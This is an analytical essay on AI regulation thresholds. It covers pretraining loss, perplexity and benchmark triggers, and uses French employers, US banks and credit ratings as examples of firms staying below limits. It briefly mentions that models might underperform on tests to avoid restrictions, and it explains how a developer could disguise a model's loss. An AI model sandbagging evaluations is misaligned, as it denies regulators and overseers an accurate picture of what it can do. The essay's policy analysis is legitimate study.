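During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Pretraining loss is the average of this loss over a large body of text the developer kept out of training.

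Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, in this case e^1.15, or about 3.2. The model is therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 would have an average loss of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2.

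GPT-4 uses about 100,000 tokens, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model that gave each token equal probability would have a loss of about 11.5. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). Small differences in loss can therefore go with large differences in ability.

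### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Those figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposes that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would set a concrete milestone for this in advance, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and developers may not be testing for them yet. This is a good argument for a general measure, since a test can only detect the abilities it was designed to measure.

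Pachocki proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems he named with loss: laboratories cannot easily compare their figures, loss does not show which dangerous things a model can do, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

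Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute as a limit because it reflects better algorithms. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train gets a lower loss from the same number of operations, so a loss limit could catch some of the models that McCandlish said had fallen below 10^26. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

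Developers would have to choose the limits quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the 13 OpenAI models in Pachocki's data, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take about two years and nine months to get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the 2026 rate. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

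### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported his objections that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, that a cap on it could push developers towards riskier training methods, and that different companies' figures are not comparable.

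Kaplan supported the first objection with OpenAI's data. He compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a serious flaw in a limit meant to cap capabilities.

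Other companies can also make a model more capable without changing its pretraining. In September 2026 the coding company Cognition gave further reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the score on its main coding test rose from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent. A rule based only on pretraining loss would treat both versions the same. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in its February 2025 abstract that a shift to "reasoning" at the time of use could undermine laws aimed at the scale of pretraining.

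The second objection is that a limit on pretraining loss could give developers an incentive to shift work to post-training, which the limit does not measure. If they had to stop at a certain loss, they could pretrain smaller models and do more post-training, which Kaplan thinks might be less safe. Nvidia responded to the 2022 chip rule in a similar way, by cutting interconnect speed while keeping processing performance.

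The third is partly a matter of units. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim pointed out. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The first model's average loss per token is 0.90, while the second's is 0.69, so the second appears to have passed Pachocki's 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this. Companies would also have to test on the same text and keep it out of training.

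With the reply, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Readers can compare the shape of the curve with OpenAI's, but not its height. The lowest point represents the most capable system Anthropic uses internally, which is not a released product.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much models improve at a fixed loss in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He fitted a line predicting index scores from loss and release date for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured loss on text written after all the models' training data had been collected, and adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so a cap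 on loss would not have restricted about half of that progress.

A model at the limit in two years would be about 14 points more capable than one at the limit today. This drift is considerable, though it may be slower than that of a compute threshold. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading closed models. The true figure under a cap could also be higher, because developers who could improve their models only through post-training would put more effort into it.

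A developer could also make its model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. Smaller changes would be harder to spot. If a model with a loss of 0.68 gave the right token a probability of one in a million, instead of 0.5, for one unimportant token in every hundred, its average loss would rise to about 0.81. That is well above a limit of 0.70, yet the change would have little effect on what the model can do. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

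Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, because some slowdown is better than none and the companies could improve the standard over time. Their other main worry is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit stopped companies from using them. Capabilities could jump if a company broke the limit or someone stole the algorithms. This objection to a cap on development applies less to a loss threshold that only triggers reporting or testing, since developers could cross it freely.

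Kaplan's alternative combines a measure of capability after all training (such as the index), direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. If a model had to exceed all three limits to trigger regulation, a developer could escape it by staying below one, as Nvidia did with the A800. If exceeding any one limit were enough, a flaw in one measure would matter less.

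### Benchmark scores as triggers

A law could say that duties begin when a model scores above a certain value on a named test, or benchmark. A composite index would make the trigger less dependent on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that it can place models on one scale even if they took different tests. In simplified form, the model behind it is

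expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one that is a unit more capable scores 73 per cent. But a model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2 per cent and one five units above scores 99.3. The same gain in capability now moves the score by about one point, which a few badly written questions could hide. The test is saturated.

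Cognition's results show how a benchmark threshold could mislead a regulator. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, SWE-2 scored 92.8 per cent, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 91.4 and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3 per cent while the other two scored 55.8 and 57.9, a gap that a threshold on the older test could not have detected.

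Adding harder tests keeps an index useful for a while, but it can change the scores of models already rated. Legislators would have to decide whether a threshold of 150 refers to the index as it was when they passed the law or to the current version. Good new tests are also hard to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

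Even a good index gives only an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above it. The interval is as wide as about five months of progress at the rate of 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier.

Benchmark scores can also be too high. If the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them, so a fairly ordinary model might trigger duties meant for dangerous ones. Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem, but then developers cannot check the result themselves.

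A score depends on how the tester runs the model, and this is the larger difficulty. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported a score of 72.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. When the model made several attempts at each problem and a scoring system picked the best, it scored 80.2 per cent. A legal threshold of 75 per cent would have covered the model only under the second procedure. In July 2025 xAI reported an even wider gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent without tools, while Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents at once, scored 44.4 per cent with tools.

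A law would therefore have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation allowed in the test. Whatever conditions it set, users might later get better results from the model, so a test score is closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than an upper bound. Developers, and perhaps models themselves, can also have reasons to underperform on a test if a high score would bring restrictions.

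A composite score can also hide a high result on one test behind low results on others, a problem bank regulators face too when they combine several measures into one score. Suppose an index is the simple average of five tests. A model that scores 60 on every test averages 60, while a specialised model that scores 95 in virology and 45 on the other four averages 55. A threshold of 58 would cover only the first model, though the second might be more dangerous. The Epoch index is more sophisticated than an average, but it also measures general capability rather than any particular danger.

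Finally, scores arrive late, because developers need a model to test, and by then they may already have used it internally, or thieves may have copied its weights. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict scores, some of them directly from compute or release date. A law could use such forecasts to start duties earlier, but if the forecast came from compute, the trigger would again depend on compute. Loss is available sooner than scores, since developers measure it during pretraining and can estimate it beforehand from smaller runs.

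### Which duties suit which measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that would make it too dangerous without further safeguards. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

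Regulators ultimately care about risk, but estimates of the risk from AI are still very unreliable, and a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mostly on capability thresholds to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, and compute would remain only a first filter.

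This division works well for some of the duties in AI law. Compute is still a sensible trigger for notification and testing, and expected loss could be a second one, to catch developers with unusually efficient methods. Restrictions on releasing or exporting a model should depend on evidence that it has a dangerous capability. A decision to halt a model should also depend on risk, including who can use the model and how well its safeguards work.

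Capability tests work less well as a trigger for security and incident-reporting rules. Compute or expected loss should trigger basic security requirements, because a model's weights need protection before testing ends. Incident reports are most useful when a model does something the tests did not predict. If reporting began only after a model failed a capability test, regulators would hear least about the models that the tests misjudged.

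### Whether a better measure makes coupling safe

A more accurate measure would miss fewer dangerous models, but if several duties still shared one threshold, any model it missed would be exempt from all of them. To do as well as the four independent triggers in the earlier example, a single shared trigger could miss only one dangerous model in 625. Neither pretraining loss nor any current index is close to that accurate, given how much reinforcement learning and test conditions can change what a model does.

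Regulators would probably gain more by adding a new measure to compute than by replacing compute with it. If a compute threshold missed 20 per cent of dangerous models, a capability threshold missed 10 per cent, and the errors were independent, only 2 per cent would fall below both thresholds. But regulators would have to test models below the compute threshold, and the rules would also cover more harmless models.

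A better shared measure therefore mostly postpones the problem. A capability threshold should last longer than a compute threshold, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous when training gets cheaper, but somebody still has to replace saturated tests and keep up with new tools. Legislators might also attach heavier duties to a measure they trusted more, and a model it wrongly excluded would then escape more of the law. Congress has already considered tying a power to halt development to 10^26 operations, even though few people regard that number as a good measure of danger.

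## Firms that stay below a threshold: French employers and American banks

Each duty that legislators add to a threshold gives firms another reason to stay just below it. Secrecy about training compute makes this hard to measure among AI developers, but economists have studied the same behaviour among French employers and American banks. French employers face several additional duties when they reach 50 workers, as do American banks when they reach $10 billion in assets.

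### The notch model

A notch is a jump in cost at a threshold, and bunching is the excess of firms just below it. In a simple model, both depend on how many duties apply at the threshold.

Suppose a firm would choose size x if there were no rules, and that n duties begin above size T, each costing the firm c a year. Size could mean workers, assets or training compute. The last steps of growth usually add little profit, so a firm that stops slightly short loses almost nothing, while one that stops far short loses a lot. A loss of a(x − T)^2 has this shape, where a is a constant for how quickly the loss grows. The firm stops at the line if

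a(x − T)^2 < nc

which means that its preferred size is less than √(nc/a) above the line.

If the government instead gives each duty its own line and sets the lines far apart, the firm weighs one duty at a time. It stops at a line only if its preferred size is less than √(c/a) above that line. These n ranges, one above each line, add up to n × √(c/a), which is √n times the range above a shared line.

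For example, suppose each duty costs 1 and a is 0.01, so that √(c/a) is 10, and there is one firm for every unit of size. If four duties begin at 100, all firms that would prefer a size between 100 and 120 stop at 100. If the duties begin at 100, 150, 200 and 250, firms that would prefer a size of 100 to 110, 150 to 160, 200 to 210 or 250 to 260 stop at the threshold just below that size.

| | Four duties at one line | Four separate lines |
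|---|---|---|
| Firms that stop short | 20 | 40 |
| Duties they avoid | 80 | 40 |
| Value lost | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Largest cut by any one firm | 20 | 10 |

The value lost is the sum of a(x − T)^2 over all the firms that stop short, which comes to aR^3/3 for a line with an affected range of R. Separate lines make twice as many firms stop short, but they halve both the duties avoided and the value lost. A regulator who counted only the firms bunched below each line would prefer the shared line, even though firms avoid twice as many duties under it.

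The table leaves out firms that the higher thresholds exempt outright. A firm of size 140 has four duties if they all begin at 100, but only one if the other three begin at 150 or above. Legislators could keep such firms covered by setting the other three thresholds below 100, but they would then regulate smaller firms too.

The model assumes that firms can set their size exactly, that they all lose profit at the same rate when they hold back, and that a duty costs a large firm no more than a small one. It also assumes that firms are spread evenly across sizes, but most industries have fewer large firms than small ones, so a higher threshold would hold back fewer firms. Finally, the thresholds must be at least √(c/a) apart, which is 10 units here. Otherwise, some firms will drop below several at once, much as they would with a shared threshold.

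Duties may also share fixed costs, such as a compliance team or a record-keeping system. Suppose half the cost of each duty pays for a system that could serve all four, so the first duty costs 1 and each later one costs 0.5. If firms can use the same system at every threshold, the comparison hardly changes, with about 31 firms staying below a threshold when the duties have separate ones and 16 when they share one.

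The result is different if each separate line has its own definitions and forms, so that a firm has to build a new system for each one. The four duties then cost 2.5 in total at a shared line but still 1 each at separate lines. The value lost is about 13 under both designs, although firms avoid fewer duties with separate lines (40 against 63). Separate lines are therefore more attractive if they all use the same counting method.

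The same arithmetic applies to a growing firm. If its preferred size rises by 5 units a year, it waits at the shared line for four years and then jumps from 100 to 120. With separate lines, it waits two years at each and then jumps by 10. It never chooses a size just above a line in either case, because it would take on the duties and gain very little.

### French employers at 50 workers

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. They list eight duties and costs that began at 50 workers. An employer had to:

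- set up and fund a works council, an elected body that represents staff
- set up a committee on health, safety and working conditions
- appoint a union representative if the workers wanted one
- share profits with workers
- accept greater liability for workplace accidents
- report all its labour contracts to the government every month
- pay more to dismiss ten or more workers at once
- carry out a formal professional assessment of each worker over 45.

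In the tax records, many more firms had 49 workers than 50. Garicano and colleagues used this gap, and the sizes of larger firms, to work out what the duties cost. The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. In France, the line has a bulge just below 50 workers and a dip just above. Beyond the dip, it continues at the same slope but lower. A fixed cost could explain the bulge and the dip, but it would hardly affect large firms, so the lower line points to a cost that rises with every worker.

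To estimate that cost, they found the values in the model that made the actual sizes of manufacturing firms in 2000 most probable. They allowed for errors in the head counts because a few firms report 50 to 58 workers, where the model predicts none. They estimated that the duties cost the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Oddly, the estimate also included a fixed saving of nearly one worker's annual wage, perhaps because the records that firms must keep help them run their business. For the smallest firm that gained by crossing the threshold, with about 59 workers, the net cost was roughly €14,000 a year.

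Garicano and colleagues' best-known estimate is that the duties cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP. Most of that loss comes from unemployment rather than from firms bunching at 49 workers, because French wages cannot fall far enough to absorb the cost of the duties. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3 per cent of GDP. Nearly all of that is the cost of compliance, which they count as pure waste, and only 0.02 per cent of GDP is lost output. They acknowledge that the duties might have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents.

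### How much of the French gap is real

The gap at 50 workers may exist partly because employers under-reported their head counts on tax forms. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated each firm's head count from social security records, which list every job separately, and the peak at 49 disappeared.

They also compared the number of workers each firm reported with the number in its social security records. Away from the threshold, about half of firms reported fewer workers than the records showed, often by only one or two. Near 50, the share rose to about 70 per cent. Firms with 50 workers were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, bringing the total to 49 in both cases. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, which continued more faintly for firms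 with more than 70 workers.

Garicano and colleagues thought large-scale cheating was unlikely, because France had 2,190 inspectors and threatened employers with heavy fines. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the inspectors were looking for undeclared workers. Tax officials had little reason to check the total on the form, because it generally did not affect the tax a firm owed.

The false total still helped employers avoid their duties. The law required a works council if a firm had at least 50 full-time equivalents, which count part-time staff in proportion to their hours, in at least 12 months out of 36. Workers and unions rarely had the records to check this, but they could look up the total declared on the tax form in a public register. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared total reached 50, but not when the true size reached 50.

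Even when workers got the records, the legal headcount was hard to settle. In one dispute over profit-sharing, an auditor working for the works council calculated that the firm had 50.31 workers in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the higher figure in 2017.

Most firms that under-reported seem to have kept growing and only delayed the duties. Firms that declared 48 or 49 workers grew about as much in true size as firms just above the line. Ten years later, firms that had under-reported were almost as likely to declare 50 or more workers as similar firms that had not. The delay benefited owners, because firms that declared 50 workers made about €55,000 less profit a year than their size would suggest. Works councils and profit-sharing could explain about €40,000 of that. Much of the money went to workers, so the owners' loss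 was not necessarily a loss to the economy.

Garicano and colleagues have a partial answer to this criticism. They got similar results with social security data, because their estimate depends more on how far the line drops above 50 employees than on the peak at 49. But this answer holds only if firm sizes follow a power law so closely that nothing except the duties could have shifted the line.

An official evaluation reached a conclusion between the two positions. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found 1,213 firms with 49 workers and 537 with 50 in the tax data for 2018, but no clear gap in the more reliable social security data. The social security data did show slightly more firms with 30 to 50 workers than a power law would predict, and these firms grew a little more slowly than others. Some employers may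 therefore begin to limit their growth long before they reach 50 workers, although the effect is small and could have other causes. The researchers also looked for firms that had split into subsidiaries, replaced workers with machines or relied on interns and apprentices, and found no sign of these practices in the data.

### Two French reforms that moved duties to the shared line

France's profit-sharing duty once had its own threshold, at 100 workers. In *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms*, Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023) found 22.3 per cent more firms with 95 to 99 workers than they would have expected without that threshold. They concluded that most of these firms had really held back on hiring. When the government lowered the threshold to 50, where other duties already applied, the excess below 100 quickly disappeared.

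Suppose seven duties, each as costly as profit-sharing, already applied at 50 workers. In the notch model, moving profit-sharing there from 100 would widen the affected range at 50 by √8 − √7, or 0.18, times the range it had created alone at 100. Firms are about three and a half times as common around 50 workers as around 100, according to the power law that Garicano and colleagues estimated, so the number of firms stopping short because of profit-sharing would fall by about a third. The shared threshold looks better by that measure, but a firm that does stop at 49 now avoids profit-sharing as well as the other seven duties.

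Bunching is also weak evidence of whether a duty is worthwhile. Nimier-David and colleagues found that compulsory profit-sharing raised the pay of lower-skilled workers and had no measurable effect on productivity. Employers had a reason to avoid the duty even though it did little damage to their firms.

The 2019 PACTE law grouped most thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 workers. It moved several more duties from 20 workers to 50, including a contribution to a housing fund and the requirement to write workplace rules. It also replaced most of the different methods of counting workers with a single one based on social security records, though the Labour Code's own count still applied to works councils and union delegates.

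To make up for the larger step at 50, the law now treats a firm as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it. An employer that first reached 50 workers in 2020 and stayed there would take on the duties in 2025. If its workforce falls below the threshold for a full calendar year, the duties lapse and the five years start again.

This spares firms that briefly grow past 50, but the reset creates a new way to avoid the duties. A firm could keep its preferred size for four years and shrink to the threshold in the fifth. It would lose a(x − T)^2 once every five years and avoid all five years of duties, so it would gain whenever a(x − T)^2 was less than 5nc. In the earlier example, firms with a preferred size of up to about 145 would gain, compared with 120 under an ordinary threshold. In practice, few French employers could cheaply dismiss workers and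 rehire them a year later.

There is little sign so far that the reform changed how firms grow. In the tax data, the ratio of firms with 50 or 51 workers to firms with 48 or 49 rose from 0.41 in 2018 to 0.52 in 2022, but it had begun to rise before the new rules took effect in 2020. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the five-year rule may have made employers less anxious about declaring their true size. They also point out that since 2018 the authorities have sent firms an official head count, which makes accidental misreporting less likely. In the social security data, the reform had made no difference by 2022.

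### American banks at $10 billion

American banks have less room to misreport their size, because regulators already collect and examine their accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, set several thresholds based on a bank's total assets. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, list four duties that it attached to $10 billion:

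- A bank had to run an annual stress test, which estimates its losses in a severe recession.
- It had to limit the fees it charged shops for debit card payments.
- It had to answer to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.
- It had to set up a risk committee with independent directors.

The fee limit restricts banks' revenue more than it adds compliance work. The cap that the Federal Reserve set in 2011 lets a bank charge 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase, or 23 cents on a $40 payment, which was about half the previous average. Federal Reserve economists estimated that the cap cost banks above the threshold about $10 billion a year in total, according to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

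The post compared banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets over roughly five years before and after the act. The share below $10 billion rose from 48 to 77 per cent. There was no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion, so an industry-wide change is unlikely to explain the rise.

These percentages count each bank once per quarter, so a bank that stayed at $9.5 billion for five years would count 20 times. The share could therefore rise to 77 per cent without any bank staying below $10 billion permanently, if banks spent a little over three times as long between $9 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $11 billion. The post's statistical test found the shift significant at the 99 per cent level, but this overstates the certainty because the test counts the same banks repeatedly.

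The same post looked at how often banks just below the line went on to cross it. Before the act, 25 of 167 observations of banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets (15 per cent) were immediately followed by a full year above the line. After the act, 16 of 217 were (7 per cent).

Most banks stayed below the $10 billion threshold only temporarily, as the notch model predicts for growing firms. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly. They then sped up and crossed it by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

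Banks earned a lower return on their assets while they held back from crossing the threshold, and when they did cross, they bought larger and riskier banks than they otherwise would have. A large purchase let a bank spread the new costs over more business at once. The rule was intended to make banking safer, but it encouraged some banks to take on more risk just as they came under closer supervision.

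In a 2022 version of their paper, Alvero and colleagues used the amount of bunching to estimate what the duties cost, much as Garicano and colleagues had done for France. The duties at $10 billion were equivalent to a tax of 0.41 per cent on annual profits. If profits are 1.6 per cent of assets, the average they used, a $10 billion bank would pay about $660,000 a year. They found no similar cost before the act or at round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion. Bunching declined after Congress loosened some of the rules in 2018.

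These estimates are far below the banks' own, which is unsurprising because banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate. Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper critical of thresholds, objects that the estimates leave out revenue lost to the fee cap. This seems mistaken, because the estimates are based on banks' decisions about whether to cross the threshold, and banks would consider lost fees when making those decisions. A better objection is that many banks may cross for reasons the model does not include, such as an already planned merger, which would make the estimated cost of the duties too low.

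Zywicki reports that the fee cap also encouraged partnerships between banks and financial technology companies, designed largely to avoid the threshold. A banking group cannot avoid it by splitting into several small banks because, as Ballew and colleagues note, the rules count the group's banks together.

### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could use similar methods, but outsiders would struggle to prove it. The New York Fed's post could not find systematic evidence of avoidance at $50 billion because only a handful of banks were near that size. Likewise, few companies train models close to 10^26 operations.

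The simplest way to stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations is to do a smaller training run. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, which would cut its training compute by a tenth and probably reduce capability only a little. It could then make up for the loss with better tools or more computation for each answer, much as French firms just below 50 workers had their staff work about 3.6 per cent more hours.

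Developers may find it even easier to stay below a threshold by changing how they count their training compute. A developer calculates its own total, just as a French employer reported its own head count on its tax form. French unions could at least see the number that the employer had declared, whereas outsiders cannot see a developer's total. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the French authorities use social security records to monitor firm size. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the records of companies that rent out chips, but these would not cover a developer that owns its data centres.

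A developer could also delay its duties. For example, it could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add more reinforcement learning months later, when it was ready to comply. SB 53 counts the later training, so the duties would eventually begin, but people would already have been using a nearly identical model.

Legislators can deliberately allow a delay, as France did. This is reasonable for duties that depend on a company's revenue, which can rise above a threshold one year and fall below it the next. It makes much less sense for duties that depend on a model's training compute, which does not fall after training. A model that was dangerous on release would probably be obsolete before a five-year wait ended.

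Finally, a developer could cross the threshold in one large jump, as many banks did. Training a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations would trigger all the duties for little extra ability, so a developer might go straight from 9 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 or more. That would be worse for safety than a slight delay, because developers and regulators learn from each generation of models how well their safeguards work. Setting different thresholds for different duties would encourage smaller steps.

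## Credit ratings written into financial rules

Credit ratings are the fullest historical case of many sets of rules relying on one proxy. By 2007, regulators of banks, securities firms, insurers, pension funds and money market funds (which invest savers' cash in short-term debt) all relied on ratings from the same few companies. Firms near a size threshold often limit their growth to stay below it, but banks in the American mortgage market before 2008 redesigned their products, because a single rating could satisfy the rules of many regulators at once.

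A credit rating is a rating agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, are private firms. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB and BB down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Bonds rated BBB- or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative" or "junk".

### How ratings entered the rules

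In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and let the rating agencies decide which bonds were speculative. Insurance regulators and then pension regulators did much the same over the following decades, according to a history by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital securities firms needed to hold against their bonds. It accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, and other regulators later relied on the same list of agencies.

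Money market funds had one of the strictest rules. They had to keep 97 per cent of their holdings in securities with the top short-term rating, according to Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*

Ratings also determined how much capital banks had to hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Accords, international standards that central banks and supervisors first agreed in 1988, set capital at 8 per cent of a bank's assets after weighting each asset by its risk. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, calculates the capital required for $1,000 of different assets. She gives $16 for any investment-grade mortgage security, but the American rule of 2001 applied that figure only to the top two grades. The table uses the American weights for securities.

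| Asset | Risk weight | Capital for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | $80 |
| Mortgage held directly | 50% | $40 |
| Mortgage security rated AAA or AA | 20% | $16 |
| Mortgage security rated A | 50% | $40 |
| Mortgage security rated BBB | 100% | $80 |
| Mortgage security rated BB | 200% | $160 |

With $40 of capital, a bank could hold $1,000 of mortgages directly or $2,500 of highly rated securities backed by mortgages.

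These regimes shared a proxy but set different thresholds. Money market funds needed the top short-term grade, while banks could buy bonds rated BBB-.

### How issuers built securities to reach a grade

Because so many rules depended on ratings, a good rating was valuable even if it contained no new information for investors. Partnoy calls such a rating a "regulatory license" because it gave the issuer access to buyers who could not otherwise have bought the security, or who would have needed more capital to hold it. The issuer paid the agency once for a grade that every regulator accepted.

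Banks could get high ratings by rearranging risk. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of mortgages and sells claims on the repayments in three classes, called tranches. The bottom tranche, worth $5 million, takes the first losses. The middle one, worth $3 million, takes the next, and the top one, worth $92 million, loses money only if total losses exceed $8 million. The mortgages are as risky as before, but an agency may now rate 92 per cent of the claims AAA. In a typical deal backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), 80 to 95 per cent of the claims were rated AAA.

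The middle tranches were harder to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) created new demand for them. A CDO pooled middle tranches from many deals and divided the pool into new tranches, and the agencies rated much of the result AAA.

That made sense only if the deals were unlikely to fail together. If a CDO holds the middle tranche from 100 pools like the one above, and five of those pools lose $8 million each, its own top tranche is safe. But if house prices fall across the country and all 100 pools lose $8 million each, every tranche in the CDO is worthless, including the part rated AAA, even though borrowers have repaid 92 per cent of the original mortgage money. Partnoy had warned before the crisis that the models behind these ratings did not adequately account for such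 correlation.

The business was very profitable for the agencies. According to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest doubled their revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products.

### When the ratings failed

Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee's report of April 2011. The agencies later cut to junk more than 90 per cent of the AAA ratings they had given to subprime securities from those years. They made many of the cuts in large batches. In July 2007 they downgraded hundreds of subprime securities within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

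A downgrade took effect under many rules at once. If a $1,000 security fell from AAA to BB, a bank using the American risk weights needed $160 of capital for it instead of $16. An insurer also needed more capital, and a pension fund limited to investment-grade bonds could no longer buy the security and might have to sell it. The same downgrade affected all the usual buyers, whereas if only one regulator had changed its rules, the institutions it supervised could have sold to others. The Senate report concluded that the mass downgrades damaged the holdings of financial firms worldwide and triggered sales of assets that had lost investment-grade status.

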